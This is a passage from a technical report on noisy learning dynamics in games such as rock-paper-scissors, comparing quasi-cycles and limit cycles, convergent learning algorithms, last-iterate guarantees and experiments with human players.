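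| Batch size N | λ = 0 (unstable) | λ = 0.00167 (neutral) | λ = 0.01 (stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| 100 | 190 | 230 | 3,400 |
| 1,000 | 710 | 2,300 | more than 10³⁰ |

Galla's 2009 letter gives the stable and unstable cases in the opposite order from the table, but the 2011 simulations and the linear theory both agree with the table.

With ten observed moves per update, memory loss hardly matters on this scale, because the noise is strong enough to carry learners to a distance of 0.1 before the pull or the push takes effect. With a thousand moves, stable learners would in practice never reach that distance.

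If wins outweigh losses, sampling errors also create a gap between two identical learners, which then grows. With w = 1.2, l = 1 and β = 0.1, the gap grows by about 0.5% per update once finite steps are included. A tenfold larger batch shrinks the initial gap by a factor of √10, which delays their separation by only a little over 200 updates.

In the Hawk-Dove simulations by Realpe-Gomez and colleagues, sampling errors likewise separated two players who both started by playing hawk 10% of the time. Which player became the hawk was random, and the time until both were within 0.00001 of a pure strategy grew only with the logarithm of N.

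### Why learners never lose an action for good

Hawk-Dove learners can settle on pure strategies because the game has pure equilibria. In rock-paper-scissors, learners may come very close to a pure strategy, but they move away again.

The softmax formula gives every action a positive probability as long as the scores are finite. An action's score also keeps changing when the player doesn't use it. Suppose X plays rock almost always and scissors once in a million rounds, and Y has switched to paper. Every update then raises X's score for scissors by 1 and lowers its score for rock by 1. At β = 0.1, X becomes as likely to play scissors as rock after about 69 updates.

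Memory loss keeps the scores bounded, which also limits how rare an action can become. With w = l = 1, β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the lowest possible probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which a player reaches only if the opponent repeats one move forever. An observer would never see an action this rare played, but its probability can still rise again.

This depends on storing each strategy as an exact number. *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* (Nicole, Sollich and Galla, 2016) instead models each player's mind as a population of N ideas, each of which is one of the available actions. Two ideas from one player's mind both play against an idea from the opponent's, and the more successful one may replace the other. In very large populations, this process follows the smooth learning equation with memory loss. In finite ones, an idea can die out, and memory loss does not bring it back because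 it only favours rare ideas that are still present.

Nicole and colleagues simulated the zero-sum game Matching Pennies. Without memory loss, the time until each player had only one idea left grew in proportion to N, as the escape time does in the neutral case. At λ/β = 0.3, it grew roughly exponentially with N. Whether learners can lose an action therefore depends on how they represent their strategies, which the smooth equation does not specify.

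### Noise on a stable limit cycle

A stable limit cycle survives noise better than a neutral orbit, but it corrects only deviations in size, not errors in timing.

Boland and colleagues calculated both effects for the Brusselator, a simple model of an oscillating chemical reaction, in which N sets the number of molecules. In their main example, one lap takes about 6.3 units of time, and 28% of a deviation across the cycle remains after one lap. The variance of the timing error grows in proportion to time. At N = 100,000, the typical timing error after 200 units of time (about 32 laps) is 0.2 units, or 3% of a lap. At N = 1,000, it would be ten times as large, about a third of a lap.

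The timing error can distort measurements of the noise. If researchers compare a simulation with where the noise-free cycle would be at the same moment, they count a delay as a deviation in size. Boland and colleagues found that measurements made this way matched their theory over 25 units of time but not over 200. When they compared each state with the nearest point on the cycle, the measurements also matched over 200 units.

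Noise can also add a second oscillation to a limit cycle. Boland, Galla and McKane (2009), in *Limit cycles, complex Floquet multipliers and intrinsic noise*, studied cycles that nearby paths approach in a spiral, so that a deviation rotates around the cycle as it fades. Noise sustains this rotation, just as it sustains a quasi-cycle around a stable equilibrium. The extra oscillation shrinks as 1/√N and grows as the cycle nears instability. If the system's rules don't change over time, this requires at least three dimensions. A single population playing rock-paper-scissors has only two, but a pair of learners has four.

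With small batches, the noise may hide the cycle entirely. Galla mapped which strategies learners visited in the three-strategy prisoner's dilemma described earlier, at a memory loss for which exact learners follow a cycle. With large batches, play stayed near that cycle. With small batches, it covered almost the whole simplex except the region near the edge between always cooperating and always defecting. When Galla raised the memory loss so that exact learners settled at a point, play with small batches again covered almost the whole simplex, so a map from small batches cannot show whether exact learners would cycle.

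### Evidence for a limit cycle in noisy play

The clearest evidence comes from how often play visits each distance from the centre. For two learners in rock-paper-scissors with l > w, this distribution has a simple form near the threshold λc. Let r be the distance of the learners' average strategy from the centre. Combining the pull and push from the Hopf bifurcation with the sampling noise gives a density, per unit of area on the simplex, proportional to

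exp([2(λc − λ)r² − (3/4)λr⁴]/D), with D = β²(w² + wl + l²)/(27N)

Here D is the average amount by which sampling errors raise r² at each update. If λ is above the threshold, the density is highest at the centre and falls off in every direction, as expected for a quasi-cycle. If λ is below the threshold, the density peaks on a ring with the radius of the limit cycle.

Whether the ring is visible depends on N. With w = 1, l = 1.6, β = 0.001 and λ/β = 0.097, each probability swings by about 0.17 on the limit cycle. At N = 1, the ring is only about twice as dense as the centre, so it would take a long record of play to distinguish the ring from a single broad peak. At N = 10, the ring is more than 500 times as dense as the centre.

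The same formula shows a weakness in the earlier test, which relies on quasi-cycles shrinking as 1/√N. At the threshold, r shrinks only as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes batches 16 times as large instead of four times. For a small limit cycle, r also shrinks at this slower rate until N is large enough for the ring to emerge. Two or three batch sizes may therefore be too few to distinguish quasi-cycles from a limit cycle.

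The correlation test separates quasi-cycles from noisy limit cycles only by degree. Mobilia calls quasi-cycles "phase-forgetting" and noisy limit cycles "phase-remembering", but timing errors eventually destroy the correlation on a limit cycle too. By the Brusselator figures above, the correlation falls to 37% after about 16 laps at N = 1,000 and after about 1,600 laps at N = 100,000. For the learners' quasi-cycle at β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, it falls to 37% after a little over one lap.

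The power spectrum is less reliable for telling quasi-cycles from limit cycles close to a Hopf bifurcation. A limit cycle that is not a perfect sine wave produces extra peaks at multiples of its main frequency, and the linear theory of quasi-cycles predicts none. Yet Boland and colleagues saw such peaks in simulations at N = 100,000 while the equilibrium was still stable. Noise makes the change from quasi-cycle to limit cycle gradual, even though it is sharp for exact learners.

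### Finite populations

Random births, deaths and imitation affect a finite population much as sampling errors affect two learners, except that a strategy disappears when its last user dies or switches to another.

Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, studied three species that dominate one another in a cycle. The equations for an infinite population predict neutral oscillations in which all three survive, but in finite populations two of them eventually die out.

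A short calculation shows how fast this happens in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors. Suppose two random individuals meet at each step and one may adopt the other's strategy, with a probability that depends on their payoffs. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the shares of rock, paper and scissors in a population of N. If one individual switches from paper to rock, the product x₁x₂x₃ becomes (x₁ + 1/N)(x₂ − 1/N)x₃. The terms proportional to 1/N cancel on average because the game is zero-sum, but the term −x₃/N² is always negative. Summed over all possible switches, the expected product falls by a fraction 3/N² at every step. In a population of 300, the expected product falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 generations of 300 steps each. The number of generations this takes is proportional to the population size.

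The product of the three strategies' shares averages 1/60 over all mixtures, so the average loss is 1/(20N²) per step. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) gives the same figure as an outward drift and finds the same value without selection.

If wins outweigh losses, selection pulls the population inwards and competes with this drift. *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations* (2008) calculates the population size at which the two are equal on average. For the imitation rule above, it is

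N = 21/(σ(w − l))

where σ is the strength of selection. With w = 1, l = 0.8 and σ = 0.45, this gives 233 individuals. Under a different rule, in which individuals compare themselves with the population average, it gives 469.

This threshold is an average over all mixtures, and the balance between selection and noise varies with the mixture. Near the centre, selection is weak, so noise always outweighs it. Under the imitation rule, the two balance at a distance of √(2/(σ(w − l)N)) from the centre. With 233 individuals, that distance is 0.31, and the midpoint of an edge is only 0.41 from the centre. With 2,330 individuals, it is 0.10, and the population wanders in a small quasi-cycle far from extinction.

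No such threshold exists when losses outweigh wins, because selection and noise both push outwards. According to the 2008 study, experiments with well-mixed *E. coli* point to this case, so a larger population would not protect the bacteria.

Mutation prevents permanent extinction by reintroducing lost strategies. Mobilia simulated populations of 300 to 4,000 individuals with mutation and measured how long they took to move a given distance from the centre, much as Realpe-Gomez and colleagues did for learners.

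- With w = 1, l = 0.5 and a mutation rate of 0.01, the centre is stable. Mobilia's formula implies that it takes about 1,200 units of time for the swings to reach 0.17 in a population of 1,000, but about 900,000 in a population of 2,000.
- With l = 1.5, the centre is unstable, and doubling a large population adds only about 6.5 units of time.

At the threshold between these cases, Mobilia found that the time still grows exponentially with population size, in proportion to exp(cR⁴N) for some constant c, because mutation pulls the population weakly inwards even there. The learning simulations gave a different result, with a fitted exponent of 0.98 and no sign of such a pull at the batch sizes used.

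The heteroclinic cycle is the most fragile, since each strategy's share falls close to zero on every lap. When Topaz simulated the political model in finite populations, the loss of a strategy interrupted the cycle. Disruption kept resurging only if people could adopt strategies that nobody was using.

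## Learning algorithms designed to converge, and what sampling noise does to them

Without memory loss, finite steps make learners in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors spiral outwards even if they know each other's strategies exactly. Several changes to the update rule make them spiral inwards instead. With finite samples, the learners still don't settle at the equilibrium, and how far away they remain depends on the method.

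### Averaging past strategies

The simplest method averages the learners' strategies over time without changing how they learn. On a small circle of radius r around the centre, learners turn by about β/√3 radians per update, so the average over T updates lies within 2√3·r/(βT) of the centre, which is 3.5% of r at β = 0.1 and T = 1,000. Averaging does not improve the players' current strategies. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that it is also awkward when a neural network represents the strategy, because it is not clear how to average the policies of several networks.

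*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) describes a method in which each player runs an ordinary learning rule in the background and plays the average of the strategies that rule has produced so far. The rule needs the payoffs against the opponent's background strategy, but the opponent plays only the average. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, a player can recover the needed payoffs in round T by multiplying the payoffs against the opponent's current average by T and subtracting T − 1 times the payoffs against the previous average.

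At T = 1,000, independent sampling errors in the two payoffs make the result of this calculation about 1,400 times as noisy as either payoff alone. If players see only their own payoffs, the guaranteed bound on the method's duality gap shrinks only as T^(−1/5).

### Pulling play towards a fixed strategy

Memory loss pulls play towards equal probabilities. Algorithm designers get the same effect by adding an entropy bonus to the payoffs, which is called entropic regularization. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) explains why such terms help. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs never push two strategies further apart, but they may not pull them together. The extra term makes the game strongly monotone, which means that the payoffs pull any two strategies together at least in proportion to the distance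 between them.

Memory loss also moves the resting point to where each xᵢ is proportional to exp((β/λ)uᵢ). This is the Nash equilibrium only if all actions are equally likely at that equilibrium. The table shows where two learners with β = 0.1 come to rest in Burridge's zero-sum game, in which a win is worth 2 for rock against scissors and 1 otherwise.

| Memory loss λ | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Duality gap |
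|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.269 | 0.497 | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.339 | 0.444 | 0.217 | 0.24 |

A weaker pull moves the resting point less, but it damps the rotation less and lets sampling errors accumulate for longer.

*Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization* (2025) adds a penalty to only one player's objective. If the penalty is small enough, that player's strategy converges at a geometric rate to an equilibrium strategy of the original game. This happens because the player's worst-case loss has a kink at the equilibrium, so moving away raises the loss at a definite rate that a small, smooth penalty cannot outweigh. The step size must be at most μ/(μ² + ‖A‖²), where μ is the strength of the penalty and ‖A‖ measures the size of the payoff matrix. For rock-paper-scissors with w = l = 1, ‖A‖ is √3, so a penalty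 of 0.1 allows steps of up to 0.033.

A pull can also be too weak to stop the cycling. When losses outweigh wins, memory loss below β(l − w)/6 leaves learners on a limit cycle. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien, in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, proved a similar result for a zero-sum game with continuous actions. One player chooses a number x to minimize, and the other a number y to maximize,

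αxy − x²/2 + x⁴/12 + y²/2 − y⁴/12

The first term makes the players circle the origin. The squared terms push each player away from zero, and the fourth-power terms pull them back, so exact learners end up on a single stable limit cycle. Its distance from the origin lies between √3 and √6 and approaches 2 as α grows.

With entropic regularization, each player chooses a probability distribution over numbers, and the regularized game has exactly one equilibrium. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien showed that if α is large enough, the regularization is weak enough and the players start close to the limit cycle, their average choices circle the origin forever. Earlier work had proved that players who start near the regularized equilibrium converge to it, so the outcome depends on the starting point. The result also depends on how the players learn. They shift their choices gradually along the number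 line, whereas a softmax learner can move probability directly from any action to any other.

### A moving anchor

Learners can come to rest at the true equilibrium if the anchor, the point that attracts them, moves with them. Suppose that at every update each score moves a fraction κ of the way towards its anchor, and the anchor moves the same fraction towards the score. At rest, score and anchor are equal, so the pull is zero and the payoffs alone determine the resting point.

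With w = l = 1 and λ = 0, a plain update multiplies a deviation from the centre by 1 + iβ/√3, which has an absolute value above 1. The anchor adds a second quantity to each deviation, so there are now two eigenvalues:

1 − κ + iβ/(2√3) ± √(κ² − β²/12)

At β = 0.1 and κ = 0.05, the eigenvalues are 0.991 + 0.029i and 0.909 + 0.029i, with absolute values of 0.991 and 0.910. Both lie inside the unit circle, so learners spiral in. The anchor trails behind the players on their path, so it pulls them inward and also slows them down. A full turn takes 216 updates instead of 109.

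### Optimistic and extragradient steps

In optimistic learning, each player assumes that the payoffs will change by the same amount as last time, and so updates with 2u(now) − u(before) instead of u(now). This forecast looks one update ahead, which more than offsets the half-update lag that makes plain learners spiral outwards.

In rock-paper-scissors, the deviation now depends on the last two deviations:

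d(new) = d + (iβ/√3)(2d − d(before))

If each update multiplies the deviation by a factor e, then e² = e + (iβ/√3)(2e − 1), which gives

e = ½·[1 + 2iβ/√3 ± √(1 − 4β²/3)]

At β = 0.1, the larger solution is 0.9967 + 0.0577i, which has absolute value 0.9983, compared with 1.0017 without the forecast. For small β, the squared distance from the centre shrinks by a fraction β²/3 per update, the same fraction by which it grew without the forecast. The centre is stable for any β below 1.

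In the extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, both players make a plain update as a trial step, work out the payoffs at the resulting strategies, return to their previous strategies, and update with those payoffs instead. The factor becomes 1 − β²/3 + iβ/√3, which also has an absolute value of 0.9983 at β = 0.1, and the centre is stable for β up to √3. Each update needs two sets of payoffs, one of them at the trial strategies.

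### What finite samples do to each method

As with memory loss, the learners' long-run variance is roughly the variance that sampling noise adds in one update divided by the fraction of the squared deviation that decays per update. The table applies the linear theory to zero-sum rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.1.

| Method | Deviation left after 1,000 exact updates | Standard deviation of each probability at N = 10 |
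|---|---|---|
| Plain update | 5.3 times the original | none, as play drifts to the edge |
| Memory loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.067 |
| Moving anchor, κ = 0.05 | 0.02% | 0.044 |
| Optimistic step | 19% | 0.15 |
| Extragradient step | 19% | 0.15 |

At 0.15, the fluctuations are large enough that the theory is only a rough approximation. The extragradient learners also need twice as many observed moves per update as the others.

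Optimistic learners are noisy because their damping is weak, and smaller steps don't help. The variance of a kick is 2β²/(27N) and the damping is about β²/3, so β cancels:

V ≈ 2/(9N)

At N = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.015 at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.01, although the learner with β = 0.01 converges a hundred times more slowly. At N = 1, the standard deviation would be 0.47, which is more than a probability around one third can vary, so these learners cannot stay near the centre at any β.

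The extragradient method avoids this limit if the trial step is larger than the real one. With β = 0.1 for the trial and 0.01 for the real update, the damping is about five times weaker than before, but the noise in each update has only a hundredth of the variance, so the long-run variance falls by a factor of 19.

Yoon and Loizou (2026) study when the noisy extragradient method converges in *On Same-Sample and Independent-Sample Stochastic Extragradient for Monotone Variational Inequalities*. If the strategies can take any value and the trial and real steps are equal, steps that shrink as 1/√t are large enough that both the current strategy and the average can diverge. If the steps shrink as t^(−α), with α between 1/2 and 1, the gap for the average falls as t^(−(1−α)) with high probability.

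Earlier work proved that the current strategy converges under a rule with unequal trial and real steps if the two steps use independent samples. Yoon and Loizou constructed a problem in which the same rule almost surely diverges if both steps reuse one sample. Players who observe each other's moves draw new moves after the trial step, so the independent case applies to them.

### The lagging anchor with one observed move per round

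Sanders, Galla and Shapiro (2011), in *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics*, studied the "lagging anchor", a moving anchor that Fredrik Dahl had proposed. Dahl proved that the method converges to mixed equilibria in a broad class of zero-sum games if players know each other's strategies and the learning and anchor rates are small enough.

Sanders and colleagues let the players observe only moves. In their main example, two players of Matching Pennies learn by gradient steps and estimate the opponent's strategy with a running average that moves a fraction φ of the way towards each new move. At φ = 0.5, exact learners converge, but learners who see only moves kept circling the equilibrium, and the power spectrum had a single sharp peak that matched the linear theory. The theory implies that each player's probability of heads has a standard deviation of about 0.13 and that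 a cycle lasts about 620 rounds. The anchor therefore produces quasi-cycles, as memory loss does. The same parameters gave similar results in rock-paper-scissors.

At φ = 0.05, the estimates average over more moves and are less noisy, but they use observations that are on average 20 rounds old instead of 2. Even exact learners fail to converge at this value. Noisy learners followed a blurred limit cycle that stayed mostly near the boundaries.

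The anchor settings require a similar compromise. Anchors that move slowly and pull strongly keep the fluctuations small, but if they start far from the equilibrium, they take a long time to reach it and keep the players away from it in the meantime.

#### Profiting from the noise

In a zero-sum game, two players who both converge to equilibrium each earn an average payoff of zero. Sanders and colleagues found that with sampling noise, if the players learn with different parameters, one of them can earn a positive average payoff, even where learning without noise would converge. Updating after batches of ten games reduced the noise and brought the simulated payoffs closer to the theory.

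We can work out who gains when both players are softmax learners with the same memory loss. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, the linear theory gives X an average payoff per round of about

β₁β₂(β₂ − β₁) / (6N(3λ² + β₁β₂))

where β₁ is X's response sensitivity and β₂ is Y's. The player who reacts less strongly gains. With β₁ = 0.05, β₂ = 0.15, λ = 0.01 and N = 10, X earns 0.0016 per round. The sum is small because each player's swings are small, and it grows in proportion to 1/N.

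Sanders and colleagues found the opposite outside the stable region, where the strategies hit their limits and the player with the higher learning rate wins.

### Larger batches or smaller steps

Suppose two learners can each observe a fixed number of moves. One updates after each large batch, while the other updates after every move but takes correspondingly smaller steps.

With memory loss, the variance formula given earlier implies that, at a fixed λ/β, a tenfold smaller step reduces the variance about as much as a tenfold larger batch. The same is true of an anchored learner if it also reduces κ tenfold along with the step. An optimistic learner should choose larger batches, because its variance does not depend on β.

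To converge rather than fluctuate at a fixed distance, learners must keep reducing the noise. They can do so by enlarging their batches or by shrinking their steps. The second option works if the step shrinks as t^(−3/4) and the pull towards the anchor or the uniform strategy as 1/t:

- The shift of the resting point is proportional to the pull divided by the step, so it falls as t^(−1/4).
- The variance is proportional to the step squared divided by the pull, so it falls as t^(−1/2), and the standard deviation falls as t^(−1/4).

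This schedule balances how fast the shift and the noise fall. If the pull relative to the step faded faster, the shift would fall faster but the noise would fall more slowly.

In *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, Kim and Alacaoglu (2026) use a fixed anchor at the players' starting point. Their method needs one noisy observation per round and reaches a gap of ε after a number of observations proportional to 1/ε⁴. Many earlier methods achieved this rate only with growing batches. Halving the gap therefore takes about 16 times as many observations with either approach.

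### How often noisy learners return to equilibrium

Most practical systems keep their step size constant, so their strategies don't settle. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* studies how such learners spend their time in the long run. It covers follow-the-regularized-leader learning in games with continuous actions and finds that the long-run behavior depends on the game.

In strongly monotone games, the noisy learners move away from equilibrium infinitely often but always come back. Noise dominates on the scale of a radius r₀ around the equilibrium, where r₀² is proportional to the step size and inversely proportional to the strength of the game's pull toward equilibrium. For any r > r₀, the average time to come within distance r of the equilibrium is finite. If the equilibrium is not on the boundary, play also settles into one long-run distribution, and learners spend at least a fraction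 1 − (r₀/r)² of their time within distance r, or at least 75% within 2r₀. The true share can be much higher. In the paper's simplest continuous-time example, it is 98% within twice the root-mean-square distance.

These results require payoff functions that are concave in each player's own action and whose slopes don't change abruptly. The observed slopes must be correct on average, and their errors must have bounded variance and be able to point in any direction. The result on the long-run distribution also requires an equilibrium strictly inside the set of strategies.

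Zero-sum games have no such pull. In continuous time, if the equilibrium is strictly inside the strategy set, noisy learners get slightly farther from it in finite time, but the average time to get slightly closer is infinite. In discrete time, the paper proves that the expected distance grows without limit, under a condition that gradient learning with unlimited strategies meets but softmax learning does not. The steady rise of H(x) + H(y) described earlier covers the case of softmax learners in rock-paper-scissors.

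Adding a pull to a zero-sum game moves it from the second case towards the first. The squared radius r₀² then varies with the ratio of step size to pull, as the variance does for learners with memory loss.

### Guarantees for the current strategy

Until recently, most guarantees for noisy learning covered only the average strategy. Newer guarantees bound the duality gap of the players' current strategies, at rates that depend on what the players can observe. These results matter mainly when the payoffs are unknown or the game is very large, because a player who knows all the payoffs of a zero-sum game can calculate an equilibrium directly.

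| What players observe | Source | Gap after t rounds | How it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A noisy payoff for every action | Kim and Alacaoglu | t^(−1/4) | on average, at any round |
| Only their own payoff | Fiegel and colleagues (2026) | t^(−1/4) | with high probability, at every round |
| Their own payoff and the opponent's move | Zhang | √(d/t) | with high probability, at every round |

Here d is the number of actions per player, and the last two rates leave out logarithmic factors. For comparison, the best methods with exact payoffs reach a rate of 1/t.

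Kim and Alacaoglu's guarantee holds for zero-sum games and, more generally, for monotone games, in which the players' payoffs never push two sets of strategies further apart. The noise must average zero, but its variance may grow with the distance from the starting point. A softmax learner with N = 1 receives feedback with this kind of noise, since one observed move shows what each action would have earned. For constrained strategies, such as probabilities, two papers from earlier in 2026 had reached a rate of only t^(−1/5) unless the players knew in advance how many rounds they would play.

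Kim and Alacaoglu also reach a rate of t^(−1/2) with a method that evaluates the same random sample at the current and the previous strategy. This suits optimization problems, where a program can reuse a row of data, but two players cannot replay a round with the same chance events and different strategies.

#### Why seeing only one's own payoff slows learning

If players see only their own payoffs, a convergence rate better than t^(−1/4) is impossible. Fiegel and colleagues proved this in *The Harder Path* with a family of games that have two actions per player. In every game, player Y's equilibrium strategy is to choose each action half the time. Player X's equilibrium strategy depends on a small number ε, and X has to find out whether ε is positive or negative.

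When Y plays an action with probability 1/2 + δ, X's average loss differs by 4δε between the two possible games, so X needs about 1/(δε)² rounds to tell them apart. If Y is free to experiment, δ can be as large as 1/2, and after T rounds X can detect an ε as small as about T^(−1/2). But if Y's current strategy must also be near equilibrium, δ has to be about as small as ε, so X needs about 1/ε⁴ rounds and the smallest detectable ε is about T^(−1/4). At equilibrium the opponent makes all of a player's actions equally good, so the player has nothing to learn from.

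This limit applies to guarantees that hold with high probability. For the average gap, the limit is T^(−1/3).

Fiegel and colleagues (2026) reached the t^(−1/4) rate with the same step schedule as above but a different penalty, the log-barrier −Σ ln xᵢ, which grows faster than entropy as a probability approaches zero. The players estimate an action's loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of having chosen that action, so rare actions produce huge estimates. The log-barrier makes the updates for those actions smaller. Fiegel and colleagues do not work out the theorem's constants, which they say would be high in theory.

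#### What observing the opponent adds

A player who also sees the opponent's moves can estimate each entry of the payoff matrix separately, so this limit no longer applies. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, reached a rate of t^(−1/2), as fast as the rate for averages. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, improved the dependence on the number of actions d from d² to √d, the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

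Zhang's players mix an average of background strategies with a trusted baseline, and play proceeds in phases. While the background rule learns, the baseline keeps the gap to at most 5/4 of its guaranteed bound at the start of the phase. By the end of the phase, that bound has at least halved, and the improved strategy becomes the next baseline.

Zhang's constants are so large that, with three actions, payoffs between −1 and 1, and a 95% confidence level, the first phase lasts at least 8.7 million rounds. At the end of that phase, the gap is guaranteed only to be at most 0.625, and the largest possible gap is 2. Actual play may do far better than the proof guarantees, but the guarantee is of little use for predicting what a player would see in a few thousand rounds.

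Plain gradient steps also have a convergence guarantee, but only in some games. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (2026) gives a rate of ln(t)/t^(1/3) under noise whose variance may grow with the players' distance from the origin. A game is co-coercive if any change in the players' payoff gradients comes with a proportionate pull against the move that caused it. Zero-sum rock-paper-scissors is not co-coercive, because its payoff gradients only rotate play.

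### When the game itself changes

All these methods assume a fixed game. *Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2025) studies games whose payoffs vary periodically, as they might with the time of day or the season. The learners know each other's strategies exactly and follow gradient learning in continuous time.

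In one example, two payoffs in Matching Pennies rise and fall by 0.1, which moves each player's equilibrium probability by 1/40 to either side of one half. The learners have their own natural speed of rotation, and the outcome depends on how it compares with the speed of the game:

- If the learners turn ten times as fast as the game changes, they circle the moving equilibrium almost as if it stood still.
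- If they turn 1.5 times as fast, the path is complicated, but it repeats and its time average converges to the equilibrium of the average game.
- If the speeds are equal, each turn adds to the last one. Ignoring the limits on probabilities, the distance grows by 0.035 per unit of time, so learners who start at the centre would reach a distance of 0.5 after four and a half turns. The time average keeps circling too.

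The equations are those of a frictionless pendulum pushed in time with its swing. Fujimoto and colleagues proved a more general version for any smooth, periodic zero-sum game with two actions per player. With some exceptions, the time average diverges if the learners' average speed is a whole multiple of the game's and converges otherwise. The proofs leave out the limits on probabilities, but simulations that kept them gave the same result, as did simulations with up to six actions per player.

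Sampling noise always contains the learners' own frequency, but a periodic game has a single frequency, which may not match theirs. Damping limits the learners' swings in both cases. If the learners in the example above also lose memory at a rate λ per unit of time, their swing levels off at about 0.035/λ when the game cycles at the same speed as they do. At λ = 0.1, the swing is about 0.35, ten times as large as the movement of the equilibrium.

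## Cycles observed in people and in trained AI agents

The evidence so far in this report comes from equations and simulated learners. Three experiments looked for the same cycles in people. Between decisions, participants saw the choices of six players, the exact mix of choices in a whole group, or a single opponent's move.

### A public goods game with volunteers

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003), in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, studied a game in which players can contribute to a pot, defect or stay out, like the one Bladon and Galla later simulated. Twenty groups of 14 students each played 57 rounds. Semmann (2003) gives the full rules in *Human Cooperative Behavior*.

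In each round, a computer picked six of the 14 players. Each of the six could stay out and receive €1.25, or join and then put either €1.25 or nothing into the pot. The computer multiplied the pot by 3.6 and divided it equally among those who had joined. If all six joined, a contributor got back 60 cents for each euro, so contributing lost money. If only three joined, a contributor got back €1.20 for each euro, so contributing became attractive once enough people stayed out.

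For the first seven rounds, the researchers replaced the real decisions on a shared screen with invented ones that made one strategy look dominant. In round eight, the most common choice was the one theory predicts: defecting when contributors had appeared dominant, staying out when defectors had, and contributing when abstainers had.

For the next 50 rounds the screen showed the real decisions. Semmann and colleagues counted how often the most common strategy changed from one round to the next, and found significantly more changes in the predicted direction than in the other. To make the cycle visible, they aligned the groups at the round where a given strategy first peaked and averaged the ten rounds from there. The three strategies followed one another in the predicted order, but the groups' cycles became unsynchronized within those ten rounds.

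These data establish a direction of rotation, but they can't be used to distinguish a limit cycle from a quasi-cycle, because noisy groups would fall out of step in either case. Lining up the groups at one strategy's peak also guarantees that this strategy declines afterwards, as it would in any fluctuating series, so only the order of the other two is informative. Sampling noise was also large. If everyone chose each strategy with probability one third, a strategy's share among six displayed choices would typically be off by 19 percentage points. Every group was shown the same number of choices, so it isn't possible to check whether the swings shrink when players see more.

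### Rock-paper-scissors in continuous time

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, removed sampling noise almost entirely. Each player in a group of eight earned the payoff against the group's average mix. A coloured triangle on the screen showed what every possible mixed strategy would earn against that mix. Each of the 11 sessions had 25 three-minute periods.

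The experiment compared games with the same equilibrium, in which players choose rock and paper a quarter of the time each and scissors half the time, for a payoff of 48. In the stable game, a win earned 60 more than a tie and a loss earned 12 less. In the unstable game, a win earned 12 more and a loss 60 less. In both games, these differences were halved when the opponent played scissors. A second unstable game reversed which action beat which.

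Players adjusted in one of four ways. In two continuous versions, they could change their mix at any time, and the change took effect either instantly or gradually, taking ten seconds to go from one corner of the triangle to another. In the other two versions, the period consisted of 20 rounds, and players either could or could not mix.

In the gradual version, groups typically circled the equilibrium about ten times in three minutes, and they circled in the opposite direction in the reversed game. Cason and colleagues measured this by drawing a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and counting crossings in each direction. Even in the stable game, groups that could adjust instantly crossed the line 24.1 times per period in the predicted direction and 5.8 times in the other. Only the two stable-game treatments with separate rounds had no significant direction of cycling.

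The swings were always larger in the unstable game than in the stable one. In the stable game they shrank over the periods but levelled off about 0.1 from the equilibrium, although the theory had predicted convergence.

The swings observed in the unstable game seem to be a limit cycle. Cason and colleagues showed that if players choose imprecise best replies, with a softmax sensitivity η per point of payoff, its equilibrium loses stability in a supercritical Hopf bifurcation as η rises past about 0.18. The observed swings were smaller than perfect best repliers would produce and fit sensitivities of about 0.2 to 0.5, above that threshold.

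The lasting cycle in the stable game has two possible explanations, and Cason and colleagues favour finite steps. Suppose that at each step the group moves a fraction s of the way towards its softmax reply. From their eigenvalues for this game, −6 ± 9√3i, each step multiplies a small deviation by

1 − s(1 + 6η) ± 9√3·ηs·i

At η = 0.2, the absolute value is below 1 only if s is below 0.30, which agrees with their simulations. At η = 0.5, the limit is 0.10. Above the limit, a group would follow a lasting cycle even without noise. The treatments support this explanation, since swings were generally larger in treatments where Cason and colleagues expected larger steps.

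The cycles could instead be quasi-cycles driven by randomness in the players' choices. The treatments with larger steps also had more of this noise. If eight people independently picked single actions at the equilibrium odds, the group's average squared distance from the equilibrium would be 0.078 by chance, or a typical distance of 0.28. Every group had eight members, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The speed of rotation doesn't separate them either, because the imaginary part of the eigenvalues is the same in the stable and unstable games, and Cason and colleagues found no significant difference in frequency.

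The experiment also tested whether the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP) predicts average play. In all five unstable treatments, average play differed from the Nash equilibrium in the direction of the TASP, but statistical tests rejected the TASP itself in two of them. Players earned between 48.8 and 50.7, more than the equilibrium payoff of 48 but less than the 51.1 they would have earned by following the full polygon.

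### Slow rotation in randomly matched pairs

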